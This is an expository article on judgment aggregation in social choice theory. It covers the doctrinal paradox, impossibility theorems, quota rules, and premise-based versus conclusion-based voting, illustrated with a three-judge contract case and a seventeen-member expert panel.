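# Judgment aggregation rules: procedures for combining individual judgments on connected questions

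## How majority voting on connected questions can contradict itself

Judgment aggregation deals with how groups combine their members' yes-or-no answers to several connected questions. It is part of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual votes, preferences or opinions into collective decisions. A court has to settle the facts of a case and the verdict that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of a city council whose members vote on building a bridge and on the economic and environmental reasons for it. Each member answers all the questions, and the group then needs one set of answers.

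The obvious method is to take a majority vote on each question separately. This works well for a single question or several unrelated ones. On connected questions, it can produce answers that cannot all be right, even though each member's own answers are consistent. Most of the rules that researchers have proposed are ways to avoid this inconsistency.

### Three judges and a contract

The standard example comes from *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993). Three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. They have to decide whether the defendant had a contractual obligation not to do a certain thing, whether the defendant did it, and whether the defendant is liable. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the first two answers are both yes.

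| | Obligation | Action | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (for the plaintiff) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 (for the defendant) | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 (for the defendant) | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly, but when the court votes on each question separately, it finds that there was an obligation, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable, each by two votes to one. No judge holds all three views, and the law rules out that combination.

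The contradiction arises because the two majorities contain different judges. Judges 1 and 2 accept the obligation, and judges 1 and 3 accept the action. Liability requires both, and only judge 1 accepts both, so liability gets one vote. The same can happen in larger groups. In a group of 101, 51 members could accept the obligation and 51 could accept the action, with only one member in both sets. Liability would then lose by 100 votes to 1.

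Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, points out that Kornhauser and Sager invented this toy example rather late in their joint work, and that the genuine cases they also studied were too intricate to look strikingly paradoxical. Their table has columns for "contract" and "breach". List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, refers to an obligation and an action instead, so judge 3 does not have to find both that there was no contract and that it was breached. The Italian legal theorist Vacca had already published a similar example in 1921.

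Kornhauser and Sager called the problem the *doctrinal paradox*, meaning a clash between two ways of counting votes. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the obligation and the action and derives the verdict from the results, but not if it votes on the verdict alone. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) remark in *The Many as One* that in most cases the choice of method makes no difference. The philosopher Philip Pettit later shifted attention to the contradiction in the bottom row of the table and called it the *discursive dilemma*. Mongin insists on distinguishing the paradox from the dilemma, with some reason, since the two methods can disagree only where somebody has already sorted the questions into premises and a conclusion. The contradiction can arise without such sorting, and the general theory developed from it.

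The contradiction also arises when the judges vote on the legal doctrine instead of taking it as given. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) adds the doctrine as a fourth question. All three judges accept it, but the majority answers to the four questions still cannot all be true. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026) gives an example without a legal doctrine. Three experts judge whether greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed a certain level by 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and whether it will be ice-free. One expert accepts all three statements, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the conditional. Majorities therefore accept that concentrations will exceed the level and that the ocean will be ice-free if they do, but deny that the ocean will be ice-free.

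Combining numerical estimates can produce the same kind of contradiction. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three economists estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which has to be the product of the other two. Each economist's figures multiply correctly. The median estimates are €106,000, 26 million workers and €2,900 billion, but the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. Averaging the estimates also gives inconsistent figures.

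On yes-or-no questions, majority voting can produce a contradiction if and only if the agenda contains three or more answers that clash jointly although any two of them are compatible, as "obligation", "action" and "not liable" do. Two answers that clash with each other cannot both win a majority, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. That member would have to contradict herself, which the theory assumes nobody does. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, states the result in terms of the connections between the questions. Majority voting never produces a contradiction if and only if those connections can be written as a list of conditions of the form "this answer or that answer", with at most two answers in each. The law of contract in the example needs a condition with three: no obligation, or no action, or liability.

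### The terms of the problem

A *proposition* is a statement that each member of the group accepts or rejects, and the *agenda* is the list of propositions the group must decide on. The *constraint* is the logical or practical condition that determines which combinations of answers are allowed. Three propositions have eight possible combinations, of which the law of contract allows four. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, in the order of the table, these are 111, 100, 010 and 000.

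A *judgment set* contains one answer to each proposition on the agenda, and it is *consistent* if it satisfies the constraint. The *profile* lists every member's judgment set, so for the three judges it is (111, 100, 010). Some authors write the agenda as logical formulas, and the constraint follows from the logical relations between them. Others, like Grandi, list yes-or-no issues and state the constraint separately. The choice is mostly a matter of convenience.

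The *support* for an answer is the number of members who give it. "No" counts as an answer, so "not liable" has a support of 2 in the court case. In *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018) write N(P, φ) for the support of the answer φ in the profile P. The *majority set* m(P) contains every answer φ for which N(P, φ) > n/2, where n is the number of members. It contains an answer to every proposition when n is odd, but a tied vote leaves a proposition unanswered when n is even. The judges' majority set is 110, the combination that the law excludes.

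The *Hamming distance* between two judgment sets is the number of propositions on which they differ. Any two of the judges are at distance 2 from each other. The majority set, which the court cannot adopt, is at distance 1 from every judge, so it is closer to each judge than any other judge is.

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns every profile into one collective judgment set, or into several tied ones. Definitions vary slightly. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, uses rules that return a single judgment set, which may be inconsistent, so voting proposition by proposition counts as a rule. Lang and colleagues require consistent outcomes and permit ties. Ties are hard to avoid in the court case. If we swap judges 2 and 3, and also swap the obligation and the action, the profile is unchanged. A rule that treats all judges alike and all propositions alike therefore cannot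 return 100 without also returning 010. To get a single verdict, the court would need a tie-breaker, such as a casting vote or a lot.

### Consistency and responsiveness

List and Pettit (2002) gave the problem its first general treatment in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. They described it as a tension between the demand that a group be responsive to its members' judgments and the demand that the group's own judgments be rational.

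Rationality here mostly means consistency. The group's answers have to respect the constraint, just as each member's do. This matters in practice because people cannot act on a contradiction. A court that returned 110 would have found that the defendant met every condition for liability but was not liable, and neither party would know whether damages were due. List also reports Pettit's argument that a group with inconsistent views cannot justify its decisions to the people they affect, or give those people anything definite to contest.

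Responsiveness is a looser idea, roughly that the group's answers should follow from what all its members said. A dictatorship, in which the group always adopts one person's judgment set, is consistent but ignores everybody else. Majority voting is fully responsive on each proposition taken separately, but its results are sometimes inconsistent. List and Pettit proved, in the first of many such theorems, that no rule can guarantee consistency on every agenda while keeping a few of majority voting's most basic features.

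When a rule cannot follow every majority, what it should take into account instead remains an open question. It could consider only which side won each vote, or also how large each majority was, or how each person's answers fit together. Slavkovik (2016) writes in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* that a collective answer should be "representative", and notes that people tend to equate this with majority support, although it can mean other things. Much of the difference between rules comes from which of these other meanings they adopt.

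### Rankings as a special case

The best-known paradox of voting has the same form. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found that majorities can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, even if every voter ranks the three options consistently. A voter's ranking becomes a judgment set if, for each pair of options, the voter answers yes or no to a proposition such as "x is better than y", where "no" means that y is better. Three options give three propositions, and k options give k(k − 1)/2. The judgments must be transitive, so anyone who puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z.

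| | x better than y | y better than z | x better than z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (x, y, z) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 (z, x, y) | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 (y, z, x) | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every entry matches the corresponding one in the court case. The constraints differ, since transitivity excludes only two of the eight combinations (110 and 001, the two possible cycles) while contract law excludes four. But both exclude the combination that the majorities produce. The translation may be close to how Condorcet himself thought. He treated having a preference as accepting certain propositions, and Mongin notes that he called the propositions chosen by the majority an "inconsistent system".

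Any aggregation rule for judgments can therefore serve as a voting rule that takes the voters' rankings as judgment sets and returns a collective ranking. Lang and colleagues also consider a weaker constraint, which requires only that some option be better than each of the others. With three options, the two constraints exclude the same combinations of judgments. With four, the weaker constraint allows some combinations that the stronger one excludes, because one option can beat the other three while those three form a cycle. A single judgment rule can thus produce two different voting rules, depending on whether the voters want a full ranking or just a winner.

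Judgment aggregation is harder to translate into preference aggregation than the reverse. One could treat each consistent judgment set as a candidate in an election, but List and Pettit (2004) observe in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a member's judgments reveal only which candidate she puts first, not how she would rank the rest. Judgments also differ from preferences in meaning. Kornhauser and Sager hold that people have the last word on their own preferences, whereas a judgment is right or wrong by a standard outside the person who makes it, such as what the defendant actually did. Asking which rule is most likely to find the truth therefore makes sense only for questions that have correct answers.

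### The seventeen-member example

The court case is too small and too symmetrical to tell many rules apart. Lang and colleagues use a larger profile, with seventeen members and five propositions, as the running example of their survey. They state it in logical formulas, but it is easier to follow as a story. Suppose a water authority puts these propositions to a panel of seventeen experts:

- A: The old factory is leaking solvent, and the solvent has reached the northern well.
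- B: The old factory is leaking solvent, and the solvent has reached the southern well.
- C: The filters at the treatment plant are failing.
- D: The old factory is leaking solvent, and the filters are failing.
- E: The reservoir will need dredging within ten years.

The constraint follows from the wording of the propositions. D requires C, because D includes the claim that the filters are failing. If C is true and D is false, the factory cannot be leaking, so A and B must both be false. E is logically independent of the others. The experts fall into three blocs.

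| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 members | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 members | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 7 members | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Support for yes | 10 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Support for no | 7 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Majority set | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Six experts accept every proposition. Four think the leak has reached both wells but the filters are sound, and they expect the dredging. Seven, the largest bloc, blame only the filters. The blocs of six and four differ only on C and D, so the Hamming distance between them is 2. The bloc of seven is at distance 4 from each of the others.

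The majority set breaks the constraint. The panel finds by ten votes to seven that solvent from the factory has reached the northern well (A), and by the same margin that it has reached the southern well (B). It finds by thirteen to four that the filters are failing (C), but denies by eleven to six that there is both a leak and failing filters (D). A, C and the rejection of D are inconsistent, and so are B, C and the rejection of D. Any two answers in either trio are compatible, and some experts hold each pair. In the first trio, six accept both A and C, seven accept C and reject D, and four accept A and reject D.

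The majorities here are of unequal size, unlike those in the court case, so it matters whether a rule takes their size into account. E is not involved in the contradiction. If a rule rejects it anyway, the ten experts who expect the dredging lose that vote because of a dispute about something else. Of the 32 possible judgment sets on the five propositions, 18 satisfy the constraint, and each of these overrules at least one of the panel's majorities.

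## From impossibility theorems to the study of particular rules

The theorem that List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* extends the problem of the court case from majority voting to a whole class of rules. It covers every agenda that contains two unrelated propositions and the claim that both are true. The court's agenda is of this kind, since liability amounts to obligation and action together. In the wording that later became standard, the conditions are:

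- Universal domain: the rule gives an outcome for every profile of consistent judgment sets.
- Collective rationality: the outcome answers every proposition and respects the constraint.
- Anonymity: the outcome stays the same when members exchange judgment sets.
- Systematicity: if the members who accept one proposition in one profile are exactly those who accept another proposition in another profile, the group gives both propositions the same answer.

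Systematicity combines independence with *neutrality*, the equal treatment of all propositions. List and Pettit thought universal domain "scarcely contestable" but admitted that systematicity was more controversial.

Endriss gives a short proof that, for a group of three, uses the court case itself as the profile. The obligation, the action and the rejection of liability each have two supporters, and under anonymity and systematicity the court's decision on each can depend only on that number. The court must therefore accept all three answers or none of them. If it accepts all three, the familiar contradiction results. If it accepts none, it must give the opposite answers, because every question needs an answer. It then finds no obligation and no action but holds the defendant liable, which the law also excludes.

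The argument extends to any larger odd number n. Let (n − 1)/2 members accept both the obligation and the action, one accept only the obligation, one accept only the action, and the rest accept neither. Each of the three answers then has (n + 1)/2 supporters. In a group with an even number of members, a tied vote on one question is enough, since yes and no have equal support and the group must accept both answers or neither.

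The proof relies on independence in the step from "the same members" to "the same number of members". Suppose the judges exchange judgment sets, so that judges 1 and 2 now reject liability. By anonymity the verdict stays the same. Judges 1 and 2 also accepted the obligation in the original profile, so by systematicity the group must reject liability in the new profile if and only if it accepted the obligation in the original. But judge 1 accepted everything in the original profile and now accepts only one premise. Independence prevents the rule from responding to that difference, and without it the proof could not continue.

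### When majority voting is safe

A *minimal inconsistent set* is a set of answers that cannot all be right, but that becomes consistent as soon as we remove any one of them. Apart from the trivial pairs of a yes and a no to the same question, the court's agenda has three such sets, which Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, list in their first example:

- no obligation, liable
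- no action, liable
- obligation, action, not liable

Nehring and Puppe proved the condition given earlier for safe majority voting in 2007. In terms of minimal inconsistent sets, majority voting is safe exactly when no such set has more than two members. *The Condorcet set* also cites Barthélemy and Monjardet (1981) for this result. The court's agenda fails the condition because it has a minimal inconsistent set with three members.

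If every member is consistent, majorities can't accept both answers in an inconsistent pair, because any two majorities share a member, who would have to accept both. But majorities can accept every answer in a minimal inconsistent set of three or more. Suppose the group splits into three roughly equal parts, and each part rejects a different one of three answers in the set while accepting everything else in it. Each member is consistent, because rejecting one answer removes the inconsistency, yet about two-thirds of the group accept each of the three answers. The court case has this structure, with judge 1 rejecting "not liable", judge 2 rejecting the action, and judge 3 rejecting the obligation.

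Majority voting could never produce an unlawful verdict if the law made obligation and action necessary but not sufficient for liability, so that a court could excuse a defendant who had broken an obligation. The two pairs would remain minimal inconsistent sets, but the trio would be consistent, so the majority set 110 would be a lawful verdict.

### From anonymity to dictatorship

Anonymity is a strong condition, but dropping it to give some members more weight than others does little to help a group escape the theorem. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2005; journal version 2007) showed that, without anonymity, systematicity leaves only dictatorships and inverse dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the opposite of one member's answers. This result applies if the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set with at least three members, and also one that becomes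 consistent when we reverse an even number of its answers. The court's trio meets both requirements, since reversing "obligation" and "action" gives the lawful combination 000. An inverse dictatorship would not work for the court, because the opposite of 100 is 011, which is unlawful.

Endriss describes a method that gives a short proof for the court's agenda if we also assume unanimity. A set of judges is *winning* if the group accepts an answer whenever exactly those judges give it. By systematicity, the same sets are winning for every answer. Suppose that X and Y are winning sets, that exactly the judges in X accept the obligation, and that exactly the judges in Y accept the action. The court accepts both, so it has to find the defendant liable. Only the judges who belong to both X and Y accept liability, so the overlap of two winning sets is also winning.

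Suppose the smallest winning set has two or more members. No member can win on her own, since she would then form a smaller winning set. The court has to answer yes or no, so everybody except her must form a winning set. The overlap of that set with the smallest winning set is also winning, and it is smaller still, which is impossible. The smallest winning set therefore has one member. No set that excludes her can win, because its overlap with her set would be an empty winning set, and unanimity rules out accepting an answer that nobody gives, so she is a dictator.

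The notion of a winning set makes sense only under independence. Without it, the same supporters could be enough to get an answer adopted in one profile but not in another, depending on how the members judge the other questions.

The proof also relies heavily on neutrality, which a court might reasonably want to give up, for instance by requiring more votes to find liability than to reject it. Dietrich and List's second theorem and the work of Dokow and Holzman therefore replace systematicity with independence and unanimity, the counterparts of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for preferences. Because these conditions on the rule are weaker, the theorems need a stronger condition on the agenda, which Nehring and Puppe named *total blockedness*. An agenda is totally blocked if we can get from any answer on it to any other by a chain of inferences, each of which may rely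 on its own background assumptions.

Rankings of three options show how such a chain works. "x is better than y" implies "x is better than z" if we assume that y is better than z. "x is better than z" implies "y is better than z" if we assume that y is better than x. Finally, "y is better than z" implies "y is better than x", the opposite of the first judgment, if we assume that z is better than x. The three assumptions together contradict "x is better than y", but the proof uses only one of them at a time.

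The court's agenda has no such chains from no to yes, because a rejection can lead only to another rejection. For example, "not liable" leads to "no obligation" if we take the action as given. The court therefore has a non-dictatorial rule that satisfies independence and unanimity: answer yes to a question if every judge does, and no otherwise. The verdict is always lawful, because all the judges accept liability exactly when all of them accept both the obligation and the action. But the rule is unattractive, because in the court case it answers no to all three questions even though majorities of two to one accept the obligation and the action.

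Dokow and Holzman proved that independence and unanimity force dictatorship exactly when the agenda is totally blocked and its constraint does not consist entirely of parity conditions, such as "an even number of these propositions are true". On agendas with only parity conditions, a group of odd size can accept whatever an odd number of its members accept, but one more vote in favour can then turn a yes into a no. Dokow and Holzman call this escape "narrow and unattractive". In *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* (2010), Nehring and Puppe exclude such rules by assuming monotonicity, the condition that extra support for an accepted answer never leads the group to reject it. With monotonicity added, independence and unanimity force dictatorship exactly when the agenda is totally blocked.

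An agenda that is not totally blocked may still have no good independent rule. For the panel of seventeen, the dredging of the reservoir (E) is not connected with the other propositions, so one expert could decide A to D alone while the whole panel voted on E. This rule satisfies independence and unanimity, and it is not formally a dictatorship. Nehring and Puppe called such rules "almost dictatorial" and also characterised the agendas that allow anonymous rules.

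### What a group can give up

List and Pettit used their theorem as a guide to what groups might give up. There is little reason to accept contradictory answers or dictatorship, which leaves three serious options.

Majority voting gives consistent results when members' judgments follow certain patterns. List and Pettit describe one in which the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the middle member is always in the majority, so the majority set is her judgment set. *Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List 2007) gives weaker sufficient conditions. The most general requires every minimal inconsistent set to contain two answers that no member holds together. The court case fails this condition because, for each pair of answers from the trio, some judge holds both.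 Discussion may bring members closer to such a pattern, but nothing guarantees it, and a court cannot refuse a case because its judges' disagreements don't fit one.

A group can also leave some questions open. Quota rules do this when they demand a large enough majority for every answer. For the court, the threshold has to be above two-thirds, which means unanimity among three judges and would leave all three questions undecided. List and Pettit warn that a group which acts only on near-agreement would be in "suspended animation". Allowing incompleteness also restores little equality if the other conditions are kept. In *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions* (2010), Dokow and Holzman show that the agendas which forced dictatorship now force *oligarchy*, in which the group accepts only what every member of some fixed subgroup accepts. If the subgroup is the whole group, this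 is the unanimity rule.

The remaining option is to give up independence, which most of the later rules violate. In premise-first voting and voting in a fixed order, earlier decisions can settle later ones. The median rule and similar rules compare whole judgment sets, and the ranked agenda rule gives priority to the answers with the most support.

Independence has advantages. Nehring and Puppe point out that an independent rule needs little information, and that its answers do not depend on the order in which the group takes up the questions. Adding a proposition to the agenda does not change the answers to the others. Independence also protects against some kinds of strategic voting. But many people care more that the group follows the majority whenever the majority is consistent, and independence conflicts with this requirement.

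The court case is enough to show this. Any lawful verdict overrules at least one of the three majorities. Suppose it overrules the majority for the obligation, and judge 3 then changes his mind about the action, moving from 010 to 000. The majority set becomes 100, which is lawful, so a rule that satisfies majority preservation must now find that there was an obligation. The court's answer on the obligation has changed, although no judge has changed position on it. The same move by judge 3 works if the original verdict overruled the majority against liability, and a similar move by judge 2 works if it overruled the majority for the action. On this agenda, therefore, no rule that always gives consistent outcomes and satisfies majority preservation can also satisfy independence.

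### The turn to particular rules

For several years after 2002, most technical work consisted of theorems like these. Endriss, de Haan and colleagues (2020) recall a "flurry of impossibility theorems" in *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* and contrast it with later work on designing rules.

Before 2006 there were few rules to study. Courts had long decided cases premise by premise, and List and Pettit discussed that method along with supermajority voting. In 2006 Gabriella Pigozzi brought in distance-based rules from *belief merging*, a branch of computer science concerned with combining conflicting databases. Miller and Osherson examined a wider range of distance-based methods in 2009. Lang, Pigozzi and others introduced several families of rules in 2011, some based on levels of support and others on the smallest change that restores consistency.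 By 2014 Dietrich had adapted scoring rules from voting theory, and Endriss and Grandi had proposed adopting the judgment set of the most representative member.

The new rules often had several names because different authors had arrived at them separately. Lang and colleagues noted that no compendium existed and set out to supply one in a survey, which they put online in 2015 and published in a journal in 2017. It was the first to compare the rules systematically, covering how their outcomes relate and which formal properties they have. By 2020, Endriss, de Haan and colleagues could count eleven well-studied rules that work on every agenda and always give consistent outcomes.

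Lang and colleagues describe this as a move from impossibility results to specific rules. That seems right about where the effort went, although some of the rules are older than the theorems. John Kemeny proposed the median rule for rankings in 1959, and Patrick Slater published another of the main rules, also for rankings, in 1961. Distance-based merging of databases dates from the 1990s. The main change after 2006 was that researchers defined such methods for arbitrary agendas and began to compare them.

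Work on impossibility also continued. Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, extends Dokow and Holzman's results to rules that need not satisfy unanimity, and gives a computer-checked version of the main proofs. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, study aggregation when people submit their choices from every possible menu instead of a ranking. They find that impossibility depends crucially on how consistent those choices have to be.

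*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, May 2026) presents a theorem on whether dictatorship is still a risk when a group votes only on claims about what must or may be true, rather than on plain facts. Some of its agendas contain only a single statement p with "necessarily" in front of it once, twice, three times and so on. In modal logic, "necessarily p" is true in a situation if p is true in every situation accessible from it. In one example, six situations form a ring, with a separate starting point outside it. Each proposition is then equivalent to the claim that p is true at two neighbouring situations on the ring.

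This is enough to produce a trio like the court's. If p is true at places 1 and 2, and also at places 3 and 4, then it is true at places 2 and 3. Accepting the first two claims and rejecting the third is inconsistent, although any two of these answers are compatible. Similar trios connect the claims around the whole ring. Nagai and Ono prove that the only rules left are dictatorships, given unanimity and a condition they call positive-negative neutrality, which requires that any set of members who can get a proposition accepted can also get its denial accepted.

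The theorem depends on this condition, which is stronger than independence. With independence alone, the group in the ring example could accept a claim exactly when every member accepts it. Its answers would always be consistent, since p could be true at just those places where all the members think it is. The theorem is therefore closer to Dietrich and List's result on systematicity than to Dokow and Holzman's. Besides proving this impossibility theorem, Nagai and Ono show how to run a non-dictatorial procedure efficiently on the same agendas by taking majority votes in sequence.

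### Choosing among rules that break independence

If every rule violates some attractive condition, the choice between rules may look arbitrary. A losing party could always point to another rule under which it would have won, and which the theorems don't show to be worse.

The theorems do not support such a broad conclusion. Dietrich and List regard them as marking "boundaries of the logical space of possibilities", and think they are mainly useful for showing which conditions to relax. On the agendas the theorems cover, a rule that always gives complete and consistent answers, satisfies unanimity and has no dictator must violate independence. Since all such rules violate independence, doing so is no reason to prefer one of them to another. Endriss reports a result by Ilan Nehama (2013) that requiring only approximate independence and approximate consistency barely improves on the negative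 results.

The rules differ on conditions that are weaker than independence but still restrictive, such as majority preservation and unanimity. Unanimity is less trivial than it sounds, since a group that votes premise by premise can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Lang and colleagues also test for reinforcement, monotonicity, and *homogeneity*, which requires that the outcome stay the same if we replace every member with the same number of identical copies.

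These conditions let a group give reasons for choosing a rule before anyone knows who will win. They do not single out one rule as best for every purpose, and people can reasonably disagree about how important each condition is. An agency that polls two regional panels and then pools their members has a clear reason to want reinforcement, because it would struggle to explain why two panels that agreed separately should reach a different answer together. Reinforcement matters much less to a court that hears each case once, with a single bench.

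## Voting proposition by proposition: quotas, premises first, and fixed order

Many committees would rather modify majority voting than replace it. They can keep voting on one proposition at a time but require more than a simple majority for an answer, which preserves independence but may leave some propositions unanswered. Alternatively, they can let the results of some votes settle other propositions, which gives up independence.

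### Quota rules

Parliaments often require more votes to amend a constitution than to pass an ordinary law. A *quota rule* likewise gives each answer p on an agenda, including each "no", its own quota m(p) between 1 and the number of members n (Dietrich and List 2007, *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*). The group adopts p if and only if at least m(p) members give that answer. When n is odd, majority voting is the quota rule with m(p) = (n + 1)/2 for every answer.

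Quota rules are the only rules that work on every profile and satisfy anonymity, independence, monotonicity and the weak condition that no answer always wins or always loses. A group that wants all of these can therefore choose only where to set the quotas. The outcomes are always consistent if and only if every minimal inconsistent set Z satisfies this inequality, where |Z| is the number of answers in Z:

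sum of the quotas in Z > n × (|Z| − 1)

We can prove this by counting rejections. Suppose the group adopts every answer in Z. Each answer p has at least m(p) supporters, so at most n − m(p) members reject it. But every member is consistent and so rejects at least one answer in Z, which gives at least n rejections in total. If the quotas satisfy the inequality, the numbers n − m(p) add up to less than n, so the group cannot have adopted all of Z. If the quotas violate it, we can split the group as in the previous section, so that each member rejects exactly one answer in Z and no answer p receives more than n − m(p) rejections. The group then adopts all of Z.

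If every answer has the same quota, that quota must exceed n(1 − 1/z), where z is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. For the court z is 3, which gives the threshold of more than two-thirds mentioned earlier. An ordinary majority of four judges is three, which meets this condition, but four judges could tie. For rankings of k options z is k, because the longest cycle runs through all the options. Ten options therefore require a majority of more than nine-tenths. Craven found this threshold for rankings in 1971, and Ferejohn and Grether in 1974, long before anyone studied quota rules for judgments in general.

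The panel of seventeen also has a z of 3, so a uniform quota must be at least 12. Only the answer that the filters are failing (C) has that much support, with 13 votes. The panel would reach no judgment on either well, on whether there is both a leak and a filter failure, or on the dredging. A simple majority could safely decide the dredging question (E), since E conflicts with nothing except its own denial, but a uniform quota applies the same threshold to every proposition.

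A group with high quotas may also fail to accept what follows from its own answers. Suppose twelve experts say that solvent has reached the northern well (A) and twelve say that the filters are failing (C), but only seven say both. With a quota of twelve, the panel accepts A and C, which together imply that there is both a leak and a filter failure (D). But only seven experts support D, so the panel takes no position on it. Dietrich and List prove that a uniform quota rule avoids such gaps only if it requires unanimity or if no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members.

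A group can ensure complete answers by making the quotas for yes and no add up to n + 1 on every proposition. The only rule that then satisfies the inequalities for the court is the unattractive one from the previous section, which answers yes only if every judge does. The panel has slightly more choice, because it can decide C, D and E by simple majority if it accepts A and B only when all seventeen experts do. Few water authorities would want such a rule, since it would deny that solvent has reached either well although ten experts say that it has reached both. A single dissenter would have been enough for this result.

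Some agendas allow no complete and consistent quota rule. Dietrich and List give the example of a government that has to judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether action is right if and only if the country has the weapons. If the third proposition says only that the weapons would justify action, one quota rule works. It requires unanimity to find that the country has the weapons, but only one vote to approve the action.

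High quotas suit bodies that can leave some questions undecided, such as a scientific panel that publishes only what nearly all its members believe, but not courts, which have to reach a verdict.

### Premises or conclusion

A court can instead vote on some of its questions and derive the rest. In the doctrinal paradox, the court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the obligation and the action, which is the *premise-based procedure*. If it votes only on liability, which is the *conclusion-based procedure*, it finds the defendant not liable and takes no position on the obligation or the action.

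The best argument for voting on the premises is that a court owes people its reasons, which also guide later courts. If our three judges vote on liability alone, they have no shared reason to give. Judge 2 rejects the claim because the defendant did not do the act, and judge 3 because there was no obligation, but the court would reject each ground by two to one. Pettit thought some groups cannot avoid the demand for coherent reasons. The forum post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* lists his examples, including juries, awards panels, expert policy bodies, and political movements whose members may leave if the movement's positions are incoherent.

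On the other side, the verdict is the part of the decision that affects the defendant. Two of the three judges think he owes nothing, and under the premise-based procedure he pays anyway. In the group of 101 from the first section, he would pay although 100 members think he should not. People who agree on what to do for different reasons still agree on what to do, and a committee that only has to act may not need more than that. (Which procedure is more often right depends on how reliable the members are on each question.)

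Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, ask whether a group can combine the premise-based and conclusion-based approaches. They require independence and unanimity on the premises, but only unanimity on everything else. Unanimity is a weak conclusion-based requirement, since it binds the group only when all members agree about the conclusion.

With two premises, majority voting meets this requirement in the court, because the two majorities share a judge, who must also accept liability. Three majorities need not have any member in common. Suppose the judges also vote on the legal doctrine, as a third premise:

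| | Obligation | Action | Doctrine | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (derived) |

The court finds the defendant liable although every judge thinks he is not.

Dietrich and Mongin show how far this problem extends among rules that always give complete and consistent answers, satisfy unanimity on the whole agenda, and satisfy systematicity and monotonicity on the premises. If some minimal inconsistent set contains three or more premises, every such rule makes one member a dictator over the premises. These premises can be consistent with one another, because the set may also contain the denial of a conclusion, as it does in the table. If the group requires only independence on the premises, the same result needs further conditions, including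 one much like total blockedness, that chains of inference connect every premise to every other. The dictator controls the whole agenda if the premises settle every other proposition.

Dietrich and Mongin suggest that a court would plausibly choose as its premises the factual and normative reasons for a decision, together with the rules that link those reasons to the decision. The chains of inference on such agendas are incomplete, so acceptable aggregation rules exist. But they conclude that the doctrinal paradox is hard to eliminate, because two findings and one linking rule already make three premises, and majority voting on three premises can still lead to a decision that everybody opposes.

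The premise-based procedure also requires a way to identify the premises. Contract law identifies them in the court's case, but rankings have no equivalent rule. In Condorcet's example, the voters could decide any two of the three comparisons by majority and infer the third, and each pair gives a different ranking. The panel of seventeen has a similar difficulty because A, B and D all rest on the claim that the factory is leaking, which would be a natural premise but is not on the agenda.

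A poor choice of premises can make a court reject a doctrine that all its judges accept. Dietrich and Mongin describe a court that treats obligation, action and liability as its premises and derives its view of the doctrine from them. In the original case, the court accepts obligation and action but rejects liability, so it must reject the doctrine.

Kornhauser and Sager proposed a *metavote*, in which the judges first vote on which procedure to use. This helps only if they evaluate the procedures on their merits. If every judge backs the procedure that produces the verdict she favors, judges 2 and 3 will choose to vote on liability, and the metavote will split the same way as the vote on liability itself.

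### Which procedure people prefer

Experiments by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon give some support to this worry. In the first, reported in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), Bonnefon asked 1,092 people how seven administrators should decide whether to move an employee to a new post. The post required someone young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. Separate votes on the criteria would therefore give her the post, while a single vote on whether she met both would not.

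Bonnefon varied two features of the story between groups of participants. The post was either much coveted or one nobody wanted. The second criterion was either speaking three languages or having strong experience managing a team, which is harder to combine with youth. The table gives the share of each group that preferred separate votes.

| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
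| Coveted post | 50% | 52% |
| Unwanted post | 35% | 42% |

Participants liked separate votes more when those votes would win the employee a promotion than when they would give her a job nobody wanted. Bonnefon reads this as a bias towards leniency. People also tended to prefer whichever procedure they found simpler, usually the single vote, and perceived simplicity had a much larger effect than the other two factors.

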